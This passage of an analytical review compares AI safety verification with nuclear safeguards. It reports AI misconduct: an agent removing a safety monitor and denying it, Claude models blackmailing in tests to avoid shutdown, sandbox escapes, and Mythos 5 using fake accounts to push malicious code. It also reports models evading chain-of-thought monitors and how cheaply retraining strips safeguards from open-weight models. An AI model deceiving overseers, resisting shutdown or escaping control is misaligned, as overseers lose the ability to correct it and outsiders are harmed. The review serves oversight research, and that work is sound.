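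This is a serious weakness for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. Their argument holds for a single fact, but less well for a long project in which a model finds, combines and explains many passages.

### Follow-up studies of 2026

Whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents from the training data, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, so that a useful article could stay in without its few sensitive phrases. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology.

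The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

Token filtering was also more durable. Restoring the lost medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, an established method for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU, much less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and rival safeguards, so their results may not conflict, but document filtering does not always give a tenfold advantage.

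Rathi and Radford also tested whether ignorance makes a model harder to control. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with the most thorough token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more of the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore limit what a model knows and also train it to refuse, but how well the two combine depends on the type of filter.

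The newest study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), measures how hard it is to undo a filter. The team worked with models that learn from protein sequences and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the training data.

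Larger unfiltered models made much better predictions about mutations than smaller ones, for both viral and other proteins. The filtered models kept nearly all of that improvement for other proteins but only 36 per cent of it for viral ones. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the protection for many other families.

Retraining restored the lost performance at every size, and the most expensive case cost about $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Almost anyone with the skill and the data could therefore afford the 10,000 steps of retraining.

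O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that 10,000 steps is not many, but argued that good data might be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. This defence is reasonable where the knowledge is scattered or secret, but weaker for protein sequences, many of which are in public databases.

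It is also unclear how well filtering will work in models as large as the most capable ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining to recover, even as a share of their original training data. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew. Neither study tested models with more than 3 billion parameters.

### Tamper-resistant training and open-weight models

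Most developers add restrictions after pretraining, when the model already has the ability they want to restrict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the view that this kind of safety training is often a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. More training can then undo these safeguards, and O'Brien and colleagues recount that by 2025 researchers had repeatedly done so within a few hundred training steps.

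Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the best-known early method. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. The paper presented TAR as the first method to remain robust under the attacks the paper considered, and as evidence that tamper resistance was a tractable problem.

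TAR did less well against attacks that other people chose. Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 found that it resisted retraining poorly and that the protected models lost fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cited both studies and left TAR out of their comparison, partly because it was expensive and delicate to use. One likely reason it failed is that developers can simulate only some attacks, and attackers can try others.

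Dozens of defences have followed, and most are hard to compare because their developers tested them with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". It introduces a shared set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Shared tests make it harder for a developer to report only the attacks a defence survived.

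In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues still describe protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem. They consider strictly filtering data before pretraining the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. O'Brien and colleagues got better results against several attacks by combining filtering with circuit breaking. Another approach is to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training and delete that part before release. The developer can then keep a complete version for trusted users, which filtering does not allow.

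An open-weight developer also has fewer ways to correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check requests and answers with a second program, or withdraw the model. Users of an open-weight model can delete the checking program, and nobody can recall the copies they have downloaded. Maiwald and colleagues warn that without better safeguards, open-weight models may keep spreading frontier models' dangerous abilities within a few months of those models' release.

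### Training on written principles

Filtering training data works less well against harmful behavior that needs no special knowledge. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, but insults and threats are common, and a model can produce them from ordinary words. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some examples of bad behavior in order to avoid it.

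For this kind of conduct, developers rely mainly on alignment training. They write a document describing how the model should behave and use it to prepare examples, rewards and tests. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

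The values can conflict, so the Model Spec also ranks instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that OpenAI's hard rules, on matters such as help with catastrophic weapons, come first and that neither developers nor users can override them. Most of the other guidance applies by default, until someone asks for something else. For example, users can have the model write rude jokes about themselves, but cannot have it explain how to make a bomb.

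Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the October revision left this ranking basically unchanged, and welcomed a new section requiring the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report evidence of its own misalignment. Under the revision, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test, which matters because models increasingly recognise tests.

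In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. They say the document plays a crucial role in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, but a model with good character might cope better with cases that no rule covers.

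Neither document shows how a model will behave. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and behave differently when the situation changes.

OpenAI has tested its models against the Model Spec, and the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the 80s, mostly the mid to high 80s, in per cent of cases. The tests covered text conversations but not agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

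### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed how far a small amount of retraining can change a model's disposition. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

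In the original experiment, the effect appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). As a control, Betley and colleagues retrained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its flaws.

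One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of author. If fine-tuning rewards code that only a malicious or careless person would hand over, the model may shift towards imitating that kind of author on every subject. The persona study tested this idea on a model with 14 billion parameters. The experimenters found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was present before any retraining. When they suppressed it throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Misalignment also rose, to as much as 45.4 per cent, as they added more of the pattern to a model that had not been retrained.

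This is strong evidence about that model, because the experimenters could both remove the suspected cause and supply it. Other models may differ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes at least two rival explanations, one based on the intentions that the data imply and another on the training process. The evidence for each comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against each other.

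Domingues and colleagues also criticise the usual ways of measuring misalignment. Most studies ask at most a few dozen questions and have another model grade the answers, so the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the grader and the pass mark. Retraining can also make a model worse at its work, which a grader may mistake for misalignment. Their benchmark uses 3,202 questions on eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and discrimination, and measures competence separately. They applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

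Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage also varied from question to question. A model's internal activity before the retraining partly predicted which answers would go wrong. Developers might eventually be able to use this to find weak points in advance.

Attempts to repair models after harmful fine-tuning have so far been only partly successful. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that gave no misaligned answers before it was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Afterwards, 40.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty reduced the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. Domingues and colleagues add that some treatments hide the problem,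 so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its harmful training data.

### Whether trained values carry over

In emergent misalignment, bad conduct spreads beyond the examples that taught it. Developers want good conduct to spread in the same way, since they cannot train on every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report some of the best recent evidence that it can. They were investigating why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down.

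They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely to blame. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but the test gave the model control of an email account and other tools. With little training for such a situation, the model seemed to treat the scenario as a dramatic story and continue it the way other stories about AI might go. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

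The team retrained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and tested them for blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. The table gives the average share of cases in which the model misbehaved.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
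| More of the same explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the model only gave advice to a person facing a dilemma in those examples, yet the training improved its conduct when it had to act for itself. It also did better on a broader set of tests than the copies trained on close imitations of the blackmail scenario. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice, and misconduct rose to 19 per cent when the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

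In another experiment the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though few of the stories resembled the tests. The benefit also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. This is encouraging because some other safeguards wear off under further training. However, the later training also aimed at harmlessness. The study did not test retraining by an attacker, which would work against harmlessness.

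The study also shows how a developer can be misled by a test after training a model on similar scenarios. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The low blackmail rate had become a poor guide to the model's disposition, because the training had removed the symptom that would have revealed the wider problem.

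Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Claude would do serious harm in some situation their tests missed, and they do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic wrote the principles, the training data and many of the tests, and mostly used its own models to generate the examples, so another company might get different results with the same method.

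### What retesting copies can establish

Researchers can train copies of an AI model differently to separate possible causes that they cannot separate in the nuclear record. For 12 of their 13 sets of harmful training data, Domingues and colleagues trained another copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. These copies showed almost no broad misalignment, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the subject of the questions had caused the misalignment in the models trained on the harmful data.

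Researchers can also strengthen a barrier gradually and repeat an attack until it succeeds. Maiwald and colleagues could therefore measure the cost of defeating a filter in dollars, whereas a Generation IV panel has to estimate a state's chance of technical failure without seeing an attempt. Another team can check a disputed result by training the same models.

However, a successful attack proves more than a failed one. O'Brien and colleagues note that their tests show only a minimum for how badly their models could behave, since a different attack might work better. TAR, for example, looked durable until other people attacked it. Random variation could also have affected the results of Domingues and colleagues, who had the resources to fine-tune each model only once on each dataset.

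The models that researchers can afford to train from scratch are also far weaker than deployed frontier systems. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model could answer about half the WMDP-Bio questions, and they did not turn their models into chatbots or agents. A frontier agent can search the web for information its developer left out of the training data. It may also be able to work out some missing facts from related ones, an ability that tests on a small model would probably not reveal.

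Outsiders do not have the weights of closed frontier models, so they cannot retrain their own copies. Much of the detailed evidence about how these models acquire their dispositions therefore comes from the companies that sell them.

Even a perfect experiment on a model would leave out most of what matters about the attacker. The $80 in the protein study covers computing but not the skill to use the restored model in a laboratory, and no experiment on copies of a model can show how many people have both that skill and a reason to use it.

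## Testing and monitoring AI systems from outside

People who cannot retrain a closed model can still test its behaviour, read the reasoning it writes as it works, look into how its developer uses and monitors it, and inspect the chips it runs on. Each of these checks still leaves them to infer something they cannot observe directly.

| What the outsider checks | What they can observe | What they have to infer |
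|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model does in invented situations | What it will do in real ones |
| Visible reasoning | The text it writes before it answers or acts | Whether that text reflects what led to the action |
| Internal practice | Documents, logs, staff and unreleased models | Whether the company has shown them everything relevant |
| Computing hardware | Where chips are, their power use, the software they report | What the computing is for, and whether there are other chips |

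The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which draws on 25 expert interviews. The paper divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents.

### Tests with weakened sandboxes

Developers often confine an AI agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it can use only certain files, programs and connections. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when a sandbox has a weakness. Siren consists of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. The model gets a routine software task, and something that would help, such as a password or a file, is just outside the sandbox. The instructions never permit the model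 to leave, but they may mention a deadline or the consequences of failure. Combining these elements produces more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same ones. Anthropic runs the models without the extra safeguards it adds to its released products.

Anthropic distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from using what is there, and calls that use "misaligned" if no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the older Mythos 5.

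A separate escape test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, gave a similar result. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39 per cent of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, a difference far too large to be luck. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Anthropic thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped but has not fully established why the newer models did better.

The rates also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox and listed six explicit rules, the models became 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing the deadlines and cost warnings changed it by 6 points at most. Anthropic cautions that Siren measures behaviour under pressure,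 not how often escapes happen in real use. As with the Generation IV method, a comparison between two versions under the same conditions is more trustworthy than either number alone.

### Evaluation awareness

The comparison is less reliable if the newer model is better at recognising a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, and a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises the main figures. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

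A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and neither the thought nor the belief necessarily changes its conduct. An office worker may wonder whether a strange email is a security drill and still handle it properly. Anthropic has a measure that addresses the effect on conduct more directly. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

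*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and misbehaves in three of the 100. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, its rate of misconduct in real use might also be about 3 per cent. But if all three cases are among the four scenarios it took to be real, its rate in those four is 75 per cent. Four scenarios are too few to estimate the rate in real use, and testers would have to run about 2,500 to get 100 that the model does not suspect.

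Testers can make their scenarios more convincing. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test, and that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. Anthropic's constitution instead asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude did, its awareness of tests would be harmless, but the evidence that it does has to come from tests too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

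An AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with operators who prepare for a visit, but measuring plutonium does not change its weight.

### The July 2026 incident

A model that suspects a test may also behave worse, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the model used fake accounts to press a real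 developer to approve malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. The team recommends that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

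This advice is sound because the original targets were real and the model had reasoned about them in the same way. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation. The advice does not resolve that disagreement.

Asking a model what it did is of limited help. In a separate study of cheating on tasks, AISI found that even when models acknowledged what they had done, they often described it as allowed, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

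### Reasoning that an overseer can read

Most frontier models write a working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have a second model check this text, the first model's actions, or both, and raise an alarm or block a step. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

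Monitorability resembles the safeguardability of a nuclear plant. Readable reasoning makes an overseer's work much easier but does not restrain the model, just as a clear view of a storage pool does not hold the fuel in place. Unlike safeguardability, however, readable reasoning was not designed to help overseers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeats an earlier argument by Korbak and colleagues that the field was lucky to get this tool and could have ended up without it.

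Researchers measure it by giving a monitor the model's reasoning and some context, but not the final answer, and having it predict something about the model's behaviour. In one kind of test that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes, experimenters add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the response. In another, the monitor has to identify which theorems the model applied to a mathematics problem.

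AISI's December 2026 results suggest that several of the properties that make AI models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One is models' need to write down their reasoning. Without doing so, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave subjects out without being told to.

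Another experiment measured what a monitor misses if it sees only actions. AISI told models to try to leave simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures leave out refusals. With its safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45 per cent is still the better measure of its ability to escape unnoticed. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

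AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI reports a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra, which AISI confirmed in an outside review described by The Stack. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that OpenAI's agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection and the model's alignment as the main one, adding that "there is no substitute for this".

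### What erodes monitorability, and what might preserve it

Some training methods can make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its conduct. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor accepts without changing its conduct. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists this pressure as one cause, along with the accidental exposure of reasoning to the program that grades answers. It adds that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on one can change the other. Its own experiments study rewards that do not match what the developer wants.

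Other causes are harder to avoid. Some designs let a model reason in its internal activity instead of in words. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A developer can fix a leak in its grading system without making the model worse, but is much less likely to give up better pretraining, which is a large part of what makes a new model worth releasing.

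Developers could still slow the decline by keeping the reasoning away from graders, checking regularly for leaks, and measuring monitorability at each stage of training to find out which change reduced it. They could also treat a loss of readable reasoning as a drawback when they choose a new architecture. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, the last being that the monitor catches harm. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where monitoring broke down.

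Outside evaluators also need to see a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic could return reasoning in full or in summary, but left it out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A summary is a poor basis for verification because another model has already selected what to include. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold the full text, since rivals could train on it, but they can show it to evaluators under an agreement without publishing it.

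Developers have little incentive to keep an AI system's reasoning readable, for reasons similar to those that hold back safeguards by design. The developer bears the burden, while much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product.

### Evaluators inside the companies

What an outside evaluator can conclude depends on what the company lets them see. METR's work during 2026 covers most of the range.

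For its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR used the model through Anthropic's API and received some information from the company, some of it through a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. On this evidence, METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

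METR had gone further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything that mattered to the conclusions. Such statements help readers, who can't see the redacted material, learn whether the evaluator thinks it would change their minds.

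For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR considered a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. It also considered a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Confidentiality can apply within the evaluator too. When METR tested Anthropic's system for monitoring agents in March 2026, it gave the company a 26-page report, but only some METR staff received a copy, with redactions.

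On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement than before in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff had access much like that of employees, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison slightly overstates METR's position, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has only the rights its agreement with Anthropic gives it.

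OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four assessors reduces dependence on one group's judgement, although all four could miss a problem outside their agreed scopes.

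Closer access has already produced a finding that tests through an interface could not. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR, in a separate assessment, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagrees. An embedded evaluator can estimate what is happening inside a company, but the company decides what to do about it, much as governments do with an IAEA report.

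An outsider's request can also turn up something the company has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August, in a set of transcripts the search had left out, which they noticed while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others of similar severity. This result is reassuring, but it depends on one of the company's own models recognising misconduct by other models.

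### Chips that report their location or workload

Testing models and embedding staff depend on inspectors knowing which models exist. Inspectors can check this separately by looking at hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and large amounts of electricity.

A chip could help prove where it is by answering a timed question. A server at a known place sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away:

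maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the real distance is smaller still. Using several servers can narrow the area where the chip could be. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device. A slow reply therefore proves little. A missing reply also proves little, because the chip may be smuggled, broken or switched off.

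Part of this technology exists. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can sign a statement about their identity and firmware, a process called attestation, which lets a customer check that a rented machine is genuine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that customers could install to indicate which country a chip was in. A voluntary tool like this suits an honest owner who wants to keep track of expensive equipment, but verification has to work against an owner who holds the chip for years and may be willing to take it apart. A state that hosts a nuclear plant is in the same position relative to inspectors.

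Reporting the workload is harder, because attestation can identify the software that a chip loaded, but the same software can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Power meters and devices on the network cables could independently indicate whether chips are training a model, since a large training run keeps thousands of them exchanging data. However, training is becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers, because reinforcement learning has a model produce huge numbers of answers during training.

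*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that resembles material accounting. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm which training run had produced each snapshot. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 1,000 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. They would have no chance of picking one if the 1,000 chips were in an undeclared building, so Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory to prevent anyone from building up a large unrecorded stock.

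### Layers of verification for an international agreement

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) considered how governments could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Such a rule might allow a powerful model into wide use only after an evaluation has found its risks manageable. They identified six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

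Layers help because a state would have to defeat all of them to hide a violation. If each of the six had an even chance of exposing it and they were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98 per cent. But a secret data centre would defeat all three hardware layers, since none of its chips would carry the inspectors' devices or respond to their queries. The chance would then fall to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, and detection would depend entirely on people who knew about the site and were willing to talk. In a country that punishes informants severely, the real figure could be much lower.

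Governments that distrust the chip's manufacturer could jointly design and inspect the separate devices, which gives these devices an advantage over features inside the chip. A state will not accept a monitor that reveals its model weights or its customers' data to a rival, so the device has to confirm that a rule is being followed and reveal almost nothing else. The IAEA faces a simpler version of this problem with commercial secrets at enrichment plants.

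Most of this is still a proposal. Attestation exists, companies already measure their power use and network traffic, and people can already report misconduct without a treaty. Baker and colleagues found that many of the other technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, and they warned that a verification system would need protection against abuse and the concentration of power. Their study covers only computing that uses thousands of high-end chips. Retraining an open-weight model can take one machine and a few dozen dollars, and monitors in large data centres would not detect it.

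## Arguments from nuclear safeguards to AI

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues base part of their verification plan on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Many other writers on AI have drawn on nuclear inspection, but very few have used the engineering meant to make nuclear plants hard to misuse.

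### What the literature covers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear experience to give advice on AI. These works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz names ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model, and describes verification as a dominant theme in proposals for institutions and agreements. Hatz does not mention proliferation resistance or safeguards by design.

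A few ideas in the review come close to built-in barriers. One is an AI version of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Another is "distinguishability", making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easy to tell apart so that inspectors can enforce a rule. Several works also propose controls on who gets advanced chips. But neither the locks nor distinguishability would make a model harder for its own developer to misuse. Permissive action links protect a weapon's owner against thieves and disobedient officers, and distinguishability mainly helps inspectors.

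The gap may partly reflect how Hatz searched, since the listed search terms include "IAEA", "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but none from reactor design. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) does borrow from plant engineering. It considers defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails, and finds that the general principles are useful but many specific measures transfer poorly, partly because AI systems can fail in more varied ways than reactors. It also draws on reactor safety, which deals mostly with accidents rather than with a state that seeks weapons and looks for the weakest layer.

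Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
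| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish incidents, outside audits and test results | Medium, because companies have to agree |
| List of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs an authority that can demand it |

These ratings describe how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. The hardware list, which is the closest to material accounting, has the lowest rating. A developer hiding a training run would probably keep it out of the news. Krawec answers that the IAEA gets much of its strength from comparing sources of information. For instance, a public database might record a large delivery of chips to a company that had reported no new data centre.

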